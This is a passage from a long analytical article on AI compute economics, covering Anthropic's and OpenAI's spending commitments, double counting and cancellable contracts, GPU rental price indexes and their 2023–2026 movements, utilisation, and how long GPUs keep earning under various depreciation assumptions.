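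The official total is higher mainly because it includes buildings and power. An estimated $451.2 billion of it is payments on leases that had not started by 30 September. This figure is close to the $451.6 billion due by 2030 only by coincidence. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, so payments continue into the 2040s. Anthropic also pays uncapped fuel costs under these contracts, so the final bill could exceed any figure the company can state today.

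The official total also excludes agreements without a fixed value, including the additional TPU capacity. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts these at a further $150–175 billion. Adding them brings the total to more than $1 trillion, but part of that sum is an estimate of what Anthropic will buy if suppliers deliver.

### OpenAI's totals

OpenAI has no public prospectus, so its figures come from announcements, leaked presentations and suppliers' filings. Each version of the headline number covers a different period, so its apparent sharp fall and later rise are not based on comparable figures.

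| Total | Date | What it covers | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | January 2025 | Stargate, a building plan whose cost OpenAI shares with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX | Four years | $125 billion |
| About $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | OpenAI's commitments, as stated by its chief executive, Sam Altman | Eight years | $175 billion |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | Compute | To 2030 | $120 billion |
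| $856 billion | July 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, traces the last two figures. OpenAI gave investors the $600 billion target in February as a more moderate plan. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, which the Financial Times reported in September. The later figure is 43% higher, but Stan cautions that "compute" and "computing power and infrastructure" may not be the same category, so part of the increase may reflect a change of definition.

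On a yearly basis, the July plan has returned almost to the level of November 2025. Spread evenly, the November plan's $1.4 trillion over eight years would come to $875 billion in five years, close to the July plan's $856 billion. If OpenAI meant its spending to grow over the eight years, the first five would have cost less than $875 billion, and the July plan may be at least as large as the November plan over the same length of time.

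AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts as of November 2026, including about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, and a combined $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras. The remaining $138 billion or so matches Amazon's share, since AIStockWire lists $248 billion of Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, of which Anthropic accounts for $110 billion. Each contract has its own term, and some may run past 2030, so subtracting $730.4 billion from the planned $856 billion doesn't give the amount OpenAI still has to sign.

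### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose a lab agrees to rent the $100 rack from the earlier example for five years at $45 a year. The lab now has a commitment of $225, and the cloud company has a backlog of the same amount. The cloud company orders the rack, which gives it a purchase commitment of $100 and the chip maker an order of equal value. When the rack arrives, the cloud company records $100 of capex. All five figures are accurate and they add up to $750, but the lab will pay only $225 in total, and the cloud company will use $100 of that to pay for the rack.

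Sean calculates that the $110 billion minimum in Anthropic's contract with Amazon equals about 19% of the $578 billion backlog that AWS reported at the end of September. If OpenAI's $138 billion is all in the same backlog, the two labs account for about 43% of it. Amazon will spend some of this money on data centres, and its capex already includes those it has built. Adding the labs' commitments to AWS's backlog and Amazon's capex would therefore count many of the same dollars three times.

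Google's $121.3 billion contract with Anthropic probably overlaps in the same way with Alphabet's own $924 billion of purchase commitments, because Alphabet has to order equipment to serve its customers. AIStockWire avoids similar double counting by listing $201 billion of data-centre leases in a separate table. A company often leases a building and resells the capacity as cloud services, so the lease and the cloud contract may cover the same site.

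AI XPV Platform, a financing vehicle, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds have committed $34.5 billion of debt to it, which Anthropic's lease payments repay, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom backs the payments. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found the details, including Broadcom's guarantee of $29 billion of the debt, spread across four other companies' filings. The debt, the guarantee and Anthropic's lease obligation all concern the same racks.

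Suppliers may also lend a customer the money it pays them in rent. Zinner reports that Broadcom offers Anthropic a financing line for its lease payments, and Forlini puts Broadcom's potential financing at $42 billion. If Anthropic drew all of it, Broadcom's own loans would cover about a quarter of the $161 billion in rent, and Anthropic would still have to repay them. When $6.2 billion of Amazon's older interest-free loans to Anthropic mature, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements instead of collecting cash.

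To avoid double counting, an analyst has to count commitments at only one level of the chain. Anyone forecasting capex should use the purchase commitments and leases of the companies that buy the hardware. The lab's contracts are the right starting point for judging the lab, but they can't be converted into capex one for one. In the rack example, $225 of lab commitments supports only $100 of hardware, because the rent also covers electricity, staff, interest and the owner's profit.

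### Treating cancellable deals as firm

SpaceX first disclosed its contract with Anthropic in its prospectus in May 2026. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. InterCapital calculated that this came to $15 billion a year and up to $45 billion over the term. If 90 days' notice was the only condition for cancelling, Anthropic was firmly committed at any time to three months' payments, or $3.75 billion.

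The contract has since grown to agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, according to the October prospectus, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the last payments would fall around the end of June 2027. Nine months of payments from October at $3.1 billion a month would total about $28 billion, less than a quarter of the maximum. That is an upper limit, because not all the capacity was available in October and one agreement could end earlier than the other.

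Kahn's total of "at least $475 billion" is too high for a minimum because it includes the full $120.5 billion, which is a ceiling. Replacing that with $28 billion lowers the total to about $380 billion. If the Nscale and Lambda contracts also turned out to be fully cancellable, it would fall to about $300 billion. The "at least $518 billion" in the September reports has the same flaw, since it includes a ceiling of $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI. However, Reuters reported that only about 80% of that sum was non-cancellable or owed regardless of use, equal to the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom.

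The official total also includes commitments that may lapse. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls under agreements that a party has the right to end, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance, a site or a permit. The remaining $682 billion or so is on firmer terms. Only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due within 12 months is uncertain, so nearly all the uncertain commitments fall due later.

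Even a "non-cancellable" contract doesn't guarantee that the money will arrive. Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The cloud companies also have to build the capacity before they can record the revenue, and Anthropic needs to have the cash when the bills fall due.

OpenAI's contracts are harder to classify. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of the $730.4 billion. Counting that amount as firm would repeat the SpaceX mistake, but nothing in the filings shows that OpenAI can cancel those contracts. An estimate should therefore list them as a separate category.

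The notice period matters as much as the price to the hardware's owner. A lab that rents the $100 rack for $45 a year and can leave on 90 days' notice is committed to only about $11 of rent at any time. The calculated payback period is still 2.9 years, but the contract guarantees only three months of rent.

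## Finding what an hour of computing sells for

The $45 yearly rent in the rack example was made up. Real chips rent by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, and the price of that hour is the main revenue figure in any payback estimate. In early December 2026 the main price indexes for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. A chip that never stands idle earns $8,760 a year for each dollar of its hourly price, so that gap is worth about $20,000 a year per chip.

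Computing has no central exchange like those for oil or wheat. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, is considering how its rules would apply to computing futures. In August it said that the market is fragmented and that most prices are set in opaque deals between two parties, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026).

### One chip, several prices

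The easiest prices to find are those that cloud companies post on their websites. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists, compared these prices in September 2026 for the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated the market before Blackwell. Specialist clouds charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour per chip, and hyperscalers about $7 to $11. Amazon doesn't rent out single H100s, so its figure is the price of an eight-chip machine divided by eight.

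Many customers pay less than the posted price. In mid-October, the median of 36 advertised H100 prices was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual neocloud rentals was $2.74, or 22% lower, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The price of an hour depends as much on the length of the contract as on the provider. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals, divides the market into three parts.

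| Length | Typical customer | How the price moves |
|---|---|---|
| On demand, or under three months | Anyone who needs chips at short notice | The provider posts a price and rarely changes it |
| Three months to about three years | Start-ups, smaller labs, and large buyers who have run short | Buyer and seller negotiate, so it reacts quickly to a shortage |
| Four to five years | Large AI labs | Buyer and seller settle it early for the whole term |

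Most of the money is in the second and third groups. A single long contract often covers 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs, and lenders like it because it removes most of the risk from falling rents. Some short-term capacity is "interruptible" or "spot", which means the provider can take the chip back, and the customer usually pays less for it.

Longer contracts normally have lower hourly prices, but a shortage can reverse this. In April 2026 the data firm Silicon Data found that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because companies were paying extra to be sure of getting chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The hourly price also leaves out the payment terms. SemiAnalysis' contract prices assume that the customer pays about 25% upfront, but by July some neoclouds were asking for up to 100%, according to a later SemiAnalysis article on GPU loans. A contract at $2.50 an hour is therefore worth more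 to the owner if the customer pays in advance than if the customer pays monthly.

The price also depends on the size of the cluster, the group of linked chips that a customer rents together. Until late November, SpaceX charged about $15 an hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12, according to Parekh.

An analyst valuing a data centre for a large lab needs the long-contract price, which companies seldom publish. It is possible to estimate it from the size of the deal:

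Price per GPU-hour = contract value ÷ (number of GPUs × hours in the term)

A hypothetical five-year contract worth $4.38 billion for 50,000 GPUs covers 2.19 billion GPU-hours, which works out to $2.00 per GPU-hour. This estimate is accurate only if the GPU count is, and it includes the price of any storage or networking in the contract.

### Where the indexes get their prices

| Index | Source | What the price covers |
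|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Actual rental deals | Hourly rental of each type of chip |
| Silicon Data | Neoclouds, excluding hyperscalers | On-demand rental |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers | A weighted average of market prices, updated hourly |
| SemiAnalysis one-year | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers | Negotiated one-year H100 contracts |
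| Platts | Daily price assessments | On-demand and interruptible rental |

Platts, the commodity-pricing arm of S&P Global, launched its index on 1 December 2026. It publishes 16 prices a day, covering four Nvidia chips, two kinds of service and two units, as 吳 reported in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026). The units are the GPU-hour and a million output tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. Pricing by token lets buyers compare chips of different speeds.

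Several differences in method could explain why the B200 indices ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 in December, with the highest 35% above the lowest. An index that includes hyperscalers will tend to be higher than one that excludes them, and SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives hyperscalers extra weight. Advertised prices also run above the prices that customers pay. For the H100 in October, the median advertised price was 29% above the transaction price. A similar gap could account for most of the B200's range, although a mixture of causes is more likely.

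Other published prices fall outside this range. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave the B200 an "implied" (indirectly calculated) price of $9.52 on 28 November.

None of these indexes measures the price in a typical lab contract. Those based on on-demand rentals cover the smaller and more volatile part of the market, so they suit an owner who rents chips by the hour but are a poor guide to the income from a five-year lease signed in 2025. The indexes are more useful for tracking price changes, if the analyst compares each one only with its own past values.

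The choice of index will soon matter to traders as well. The exchange operator CME Group plans to offer futures contracts based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes if regulators approve, according to its *The new currency for the AI economy*. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. A chip owner could use the contracts to lock in a price, but they would give imperfect protection to anyone whose own rents follow hyperscaler prices or long-term rental contracts.

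### Prices from 2023 to autumn 2026

*The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the on-demand price of an H100 passed $9 an hour in 2023, as buyers rushed to get GPUs after ChatGPT's launch. Customers who signed one-year contracts that year paid about $3. The $9 price was for getting a chip immediately, so a payback estimate that applied it to a whole data centre would have been about three times too optimistic.

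SemiAnalysis' published history shows both prices falling over the following two years. The one-year range covers the middle half of the prices it surveyed.

| Period | H100 composite index | H100 one-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
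| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

By October 2025 the composite had fallen 57% and the middle of the one-year range had fallen 43%. Eugene Cheah, co-founder of Featherless AI, had already called the decline a burst bubble in *$2 H100s* (2024). Smaller providers made most of the price cuts. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their prices largely unchanged, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce.

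Most people in the industry expected the fall to continue. Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply, so their arrival should have pushed down the price of H100s. Analysts also assumed that chips would soon earn too little, so they criticised companies that spread the cost of their chips over six years.

The typical one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and some customers renewed at the same rates they had agreed two or three years before. AI agents, which carry out long tasks and use far more computing than a chatbot, were a large part of the new demand. Supply also tightened, as memory prices rose so sharply that server makers raised their own prices and some cloud companies postponed or cancelled purchases.

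The composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 while one-year prices rose by nearly 40%. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, but providers seldom change their posted prices, so the shortage showed up in availability first. Silicon Data did detect a rise. Its founder, Carmen Li, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand prices at neoclouds had risen 15–20% since January for the H100, the B200 and the A100, the generation before the H100. Prices for all three had fallen in 2025. The shortage raised the A100's price even though the chip had been on the market for more than five years.

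The B200's rental price rose much faster later in the spring. On Ornn's index, it went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in April, according to Tunguz, who noticed that jumps often came around the release of major new models. The price gap between the B200 and the H200, which is an H100 with more memory, widened from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour.

Two temporary slumps followed. In May the H200 fell by about 40% in three weeks, from $7 to about $4, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. The B200 fell after peaking at $6.11 on 30 May, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would return to that level, as TechNews reported in *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By late November the H200 was back at about $6.53, and in December even the lowest B200 index was above the May peak. In early May the H200 had also rented for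 more than the newer B200 did at its peak weeks later, which suggests that a few urgent buyers can set an hourly price.

### The fall in November 2026

Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. That report, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, described a "sudden overhang of supply".

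A fall in multi-year prices matters more for payback than the slumps in May and June, because long contracts finance most new data centres. If the rent on the $100 rack fell by 30%, from $45 to $31.50, the payback period would rise from 2.9 years to 4.7. A 40% fall would raise it to 5.9 years, longer than the rack's assumed life. Owners with older fixed-price contracts would lose nothing until those contracts ended.

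Cheah gave the most specific evidence for the fall. He said Featherless AI had just agreed three- to five-year leases on B200s and B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, at 20% below October's average rent. That discount is substantial, but smaller than the headline figure, and it comes from one buyer.

SpaceX made a larger cut, lowering the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to $10–12 an hour, which is close to what its large customers already paid. It may therefore have removed a premium that small customers paid during the shortage, without changing the price of large clusters. Elon Musk confirmed the cut and said that prices for large training clusters were still rising, though he has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out such clusters.

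Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, according to Parekh. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. This is weak evidence of falling demand from Anthropic, which has signed hundreds of billions of dollars of leases on newer capacity and may be replacing old chips. Either way, other owners now have to compete with about 50,000 more H200s.

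On Ornn's index, B300 rents fell 24% from mid-October to late November. H200 rents fell 16% and B200 rents about 9% from early November, though B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August. In the EconoTimes figures, which cover the week to 28 November, the B200 rose 4.7%, the B300 fell 5.7%, and the H100 and H200 both rose. Ornn's B200 figures run only to 24 November, so the two sources may cover a fall and the start of a recovery, or they may measure different things.

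### Explanations for the fall

New US export controls stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in South-East Asia. Suppliers can redirect chips meant for those customers to the United States, adding to supply there. This would be a one-off increase, so if it is the main cause of falling prices, they should settle once American customers have absorbed the extra chips.

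Higher borrowing costs make it harder for AI companies to sign long contracts, especially if they must pay a large share in advance. Small customers probably feel this first, which fits SpaceX's cut to small-cluster prices and Musk's claim about large-cluster prices. But higher borrowing costs don't explain why multi-year prices, which depend heavily on the big labs, would fall by more than on-demand prices.

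A company whose data centre is behind schedule has nowhere to put new servers, so it orders fewer and sellers are left with unsold stock. But the delay also keeps those servers out of the rental market, which should raise the rent on chips that already have power and cooling. Construction delays therefore explain unsold servers better than they explain falling rents.

Some developers may have signed contracts for more capacity than they needed during the shortage. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* attributed this to brokers, who said that start-ups were quietly looking for other customers for their capacity. Subletting is ambiguous evidence of over-ordering, because SemiAnalysis also found renters subletting parts of their clusters in the spring, when chips were almost impossible to get. Tenants sublet at a profit in a shortage but at a loss in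 a glut, and the brokers' accounts are too general to show whether the sublet price is above or below what the tenant pays.

Expected supply may also affect prices. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. An owner whose leases end soon has good reason to sign tenants before those chips arrive, even at a lower price. SemiAnalysis said SpaceX moved first for this reason, since most of its leases are short. On this view, the November prices partly reflect an expected surplus.

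The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, wrote that the fall had only just begun if the reports were right. The H200's recovery after May is a reason for caution about that prediction, but the May slump affected hourly rents, while the November reports also concern multi-year contracts. Of the explanations, over-ordering would be the most worrying for payback, because it would mean that part of the earlier demand was never real.

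### How utilisation changes the price

An owner earns the rental price only on the hours it sells. Utilisation is the share of available GPU-hours that are sold or used, so the effective price is:

Revenue per available GPU-hour = rental price × utilisation

An owner that charges $4 an hour and sells 60% of its hours earns $2.40 per available hour, less than one that charges $2.50 and sells all of them. Leaving 30% of the hours unsold reduces revenue as much as a 30% price cut, though an idle chip uses less electricity.

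*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how cloud companies bill for AI models, includes a model of what a GPU-hour costs to provide. It starts with an eight-GPU server that costs $285,000 and adds 18% for networking and storage, which brings the total to $336,300. Spread over five years at 9.33% interest, that comes to about $87,200 a year. Maintenance and other operations add about $11,800 a year, and data centre space adds about $20,200. The total is about $119,200 a year for 70,080 available GPU-hours, or $1.70 per GPU-hour before electricity.

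| Utilisation | Cost per hour in use |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.89 |
| 70% | $2.43 |
| 50% | $3.40 |

Dividing $1.70 by the rental price gives the utilisation the owner needs to cover these costs. At October's H100 transaction price of $2.74, the required utilisation is 62%. At $1.70, the typical one-year price in October 2025, the owner would need to sell every hour and would still have to pay for electricity. These figures are illustrative because server prices and interest rates vary.

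Under a take-or-pay contract the customer bears this risk, and the owner's utilisation is in effect 100% for as long as the customer pays. If a developer pays $2.50 an hour for a cluster and uses only 60% of it, each hour it uses costs $4.17. Subletting the other 40% for $1.50 an hour, a dollar less than the developer pays, lowers that cost to $3.17.

Subletting can push rents down quickly because a developer with spare capacity owes its own rent anyway and gains from almost any price, while an owner deciding whether to buy another server needs a price that covers the server's full cost. Developers offer their spare capacity privately, so much of it may never appear in a price index.

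Companies rarely publish utilisation, and a price index covers only hours that someone has bought or offered for sale. A payback estimate that multiplies an index price by every hour in the year therefore gives the most the chip could earn at that price. For on-demand rental, SemiAnalysis considers utilisation a better measure of demand than price, because providers usually change prices only when their chips are full or too many are idle.

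## Estimating how many years a chip keeps earning

A chip's rental price gives its income for one year, but a payback estimate also needs the number of years that income will last. Analysts disagree about the number of years partly because a chip's "life" can mean three things.

| Life | What ends it | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical life | A fault not worth repairing | Failure records from large computer clusters |
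| Economic life | The chip no longer earns more than it costs to run | Rents, running costs and retirement dates |
| Useful life | The company's own estimate, used for depreciation | Annual reports |

A chip's physical, accounting and economic lifespans can differ by years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the rent of an A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and the cash cost of running it at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data centre space. A company that bought an A100 in 2020 and depreciated it over five years would have valued it at zero by 2025. In 2026 the chip still worked and rented for at least two and a half times its running cost.

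Zeoli calculates that the A100's rent has fallen about 18% a year. At that rate, the rent would reach $0.40 an hour between 2031 and 2033, more than ten years after launch. The calculation starts from Amazon's posted price of $4.10, and hyperscalers post higher prices than most of the market, so the true decline was probably slower. But owners may struggle to sell every hour of a ten-year-old chip, which would end its economic life sooner.

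### The lives companies have chosen

No company in the table below reports a life for GPUs alone. They give one for servers, which includes ordinary machines.

| Company | Server life in latest annual report | Changes since 2020, with any reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some servers | 3 to 4 years in 2020. 4 to 5 in 2022 (better hardware, software and data centre design). 5 to 6 in 2024. Back to 5 for some in 2025 (faster progress in technology, particularly AI) |
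| Alphabet | Generally six years | 3 to 4 years in 2021. 4 to 6 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | 3 to 4 years in 2020. 4 to 6 in July 2022 (more efficient software, advances in technology) |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Five years by 2024. Most servers to 5.5 in 2025 (a review of useful lives) |
| Oracle | One to 40 years for all property and equipment | 4 to 5 years in fiscal 2023. 5 to 6 in fiscal 2025 |
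| CoreWeave | Six years | 5 to 6 years in 2023 |

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures for Alphabet, Meta and CoreWeave, and Microsoft's come from its report for the year to June 2026. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* explains the 2022 change. Microsoft's July 2026 extension covered data centres and offices but not servers.

On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful lives it uses to calculate depreciation, while Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's change raised its 2025 depreciation by $1.4 billion and lowered its net income by $1.0 billion, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Meta's change cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs.

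Amazon's reversal is smaller than its earlier extensions, which cut depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2024, but the reversal's effect grew through 2025. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* lists $217 million, $280 million and $392 million for the first three quarters, which leaves about $510 million for the fourth.

Both companies may be right about their own servers. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) explains that under US accounting rules, an asset's useful life reflects how the company intends to use it. Meta doesn't rent out computing, so it can keep using an old chip for its own advertising systems for as long as that helps. Amazon has to find a customer who prefers the old chip at its price to a newer one.

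The six-year figure also predates most AI spending. theCUBE Research found that the big cloud companies had settled on roughly six years by 2023. Usvyatsky adds that they chose it when their fleets were mostly ordinary processors, then kept applying it as the share of GPUs grew. In December 2025 she expected companies that assume a six-year life to follow Amazon and shorten it. Alphabet, Microsoft and CoreWeave had not shortened theirs in their latest annual reports.

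### What the choice does to profit

Most of these companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers that bring in $35 billion a year after operating costs, the same proportions as the rack in the earlier example.

| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Profit in year 1 | Cash after operating costs in year 1 | Simple payback |
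|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $16.7 billion | $18.3 billion | $35 billion | 2.9 years |
| Five years | $20.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $35 billion | 2.9 years |
| Three years | $33.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $35 billion | 2.9 years |

Shortening the depreciation period from six years to three cuts first-year profit by 91% but doesn't change the payback period, because the payback formula excludes depreciation.

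The choice of useful life also leaves total profit unchanged. If servers that cost $100 billion earn $35 billion a year for five years and then stop, total profit is $75 billion whichever life the company chooses. With a six-year life, the company reports a profit of $18.3 billion a year for five years and then writes off the remaining $16.7 billion. With a three-year life, it reports almost no profit for three years and $35 billion in each of the next two.

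A change in a chip's estimated useful life affects only future depreciation, so a company that shortens the estimate late must depreciate the remaining book value over fewer years. After two years on a six-year schedule, the servers still have a book value of $66.7 billion. If the company then decided they would last only three years in total, it would have to depreciate the whole $66.7 billion in the third year.

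Straight-line depreciation has risen as a share of sales at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Based on quarterly figures that Hudson Labs collected, it was 11% of sales in the first quarter of 2024, 15% a year later and 19% in the first quarter of 2026. AWS's operating margin was about 38% at both the start and end of that period, so its other costs must have fallen relative to sales.

Accounting rules sometimes force a write-down, but the test is lenient. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that a US company writes equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the book value. Suppose a rack has a book value of $80 and is expected to bring in $21.25 a year for four more years. It needs no write-down because the cash adds up to $85, even though that cash is worth only about $67 at a 10% discount rate.

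### Burry's charge and Nvidia's reply

In November 2025 Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by assuming longer useful lives for their equipment. CNBC's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings* quotes a post in which he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that Nvidia brings out new chips every two to three years, so companies buying more of them should not assume longer lives. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

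Burry's estimate of the extra depreciation averages about $59 billion a year. Cutting a six-year life to three adds $16.7 billion a year for every $100 billion of servers, so his estimate implies about $350 billion of servers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have since planned to spend at least $720 billion in 2026. If 60% of that buys servers, the shorter life would add $72 billion a year to depreciation on that year's purchases alone. If servers have the short life Burry assumes, his estimate is now too low.

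The accusation of fraud is harder to defend. Usvyatsky points out that a useful life is an estimate, and that auditors have to accept any change to it. To call the estimate an error, a critic would need to show that it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time or that the company broke the accounting rules, not just that the outcome was worse than expected.

Nvidia replied with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts that named Burry, according to Dubach. Its main argument on depreciation was that A100s sold in 2020 were still running at high utilisation. Nvidia has an interest in making this case, since customers will pay more for a chip they expect to last. Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reported that Burry stood by his analysis.

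*Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) reports that CoreWeave also defended long useful lives for its chips, citing its five-year customer contracts and resale values of 95% for A100s and H100s. The 95% is implausible as a resale price, since the A100's rent has fallen by more than half. It would make more sense as the rent on a renewed contract as a share of the old rent.

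Burry replies that full bookings for old chips show only that the chips are in physical use, according to Webull. Rajgopal, writing a year later, agrees that old chips that still work don't prove the accounting right. An owner can keep any chip booked by cutting its rent far enough, so the rent matters more than the utilisation.

Rents in 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of Burry's claim. The H100 came out in 2022 and still rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, well above its running cost. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) made this argument on 15 November. Rents fell later that month. The fall doesn't show that chips last only three years, but it makes rents during the shortage a poor guide to the years ahead.

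The cloud companies' own evidence is mostly about whether old chips still run. According to Goedecke, the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on 18 November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. A year earlier, he had said that Microsoft was spreading out its purchases so that its chips wouldn't all become obsolete together, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). The two statements are compatible, but in the earlier one he treated obsolescence as a risk to plan for.

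### How long the hardware runs

Operators' records suggest that busy GPUs last much longer than the one to three years often claimed. According to Zeoli, that claim comes from a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed architect at Alphabet.

The most quoted failure figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 interruptions work out to about nine a year for every 100 chips, which some commentators read as a 9% yearly failure rate. But an interruption doesn't always mean that a chip has to be replaced, and Zeoli notes that most memory errors need only a small software repair and a restart.

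Replacement records from Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, are closer to what an owner needs:

| Chips on Delta | Period observed | Cards replaced | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 A100s | 895 days | 4 | 0.36% |
| 608 H100s | 146 days | 2 | 0.82% |

Two replacements are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If failures occur at random, the H100 data are consistent with an annual rate of anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. Even at 3%, five out of six cards would still be working after six years.

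Delta's H100 record covers less than five months, so it can't show whether failures rise with age. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has better data on ageing. It ran 27,756 V100s, an older Nvidia chip, at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% had a double-bit error, a serious memory error. Other faults may have put more of the chips out of service. Today's liquid-cooled racks run far hotter and denser than these machines did, and nobody has five years of data on them.

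The operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use GPUs for intensive computing for five to six years, during which the machines are busy 85–94% of the time, then move them to lighter work for several more years, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026). This is evidence that five or six years of intensive use is technically possible. It is weaker evidence of how long a chip keeps earning, because a public research centre doesn't have to find paying customers for old chips.

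Cloud companies have also kept old chips for a long time. By Zeoli's count, Google Cloud shut down its last P100 machines in September 2026, nine years after launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in 2025 after eight years. But Azure had scheduled its own P100 machines for retirement in 2023, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*. Google kept the same chip about three years longer than Azure, which suggests the retirement date was a business decision and not a technical limit.

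Retirement dates also overstate the life of the average chip, because cloud companies keep buying a model for years after launch. A V100 installed in 2020 and retired in 2025 lasted five years, not the eight since the model's launch. Nor do the dates show how many chips the company had already removed without announcing it, or how cheaply it rented out the rest.

### When a newer chip takes the old one's power

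A chip that works and covers its running cost may still lose its place if its site has no spare power. The owner's decision depends on what a new chip would earn from the same electricity after paying for itself. For an equal amount of power, it pays to replace the old chip when:

New chip's yearly cash after operating costs − new chip's yearly capital cost > old chip's yearly cash after operating costs

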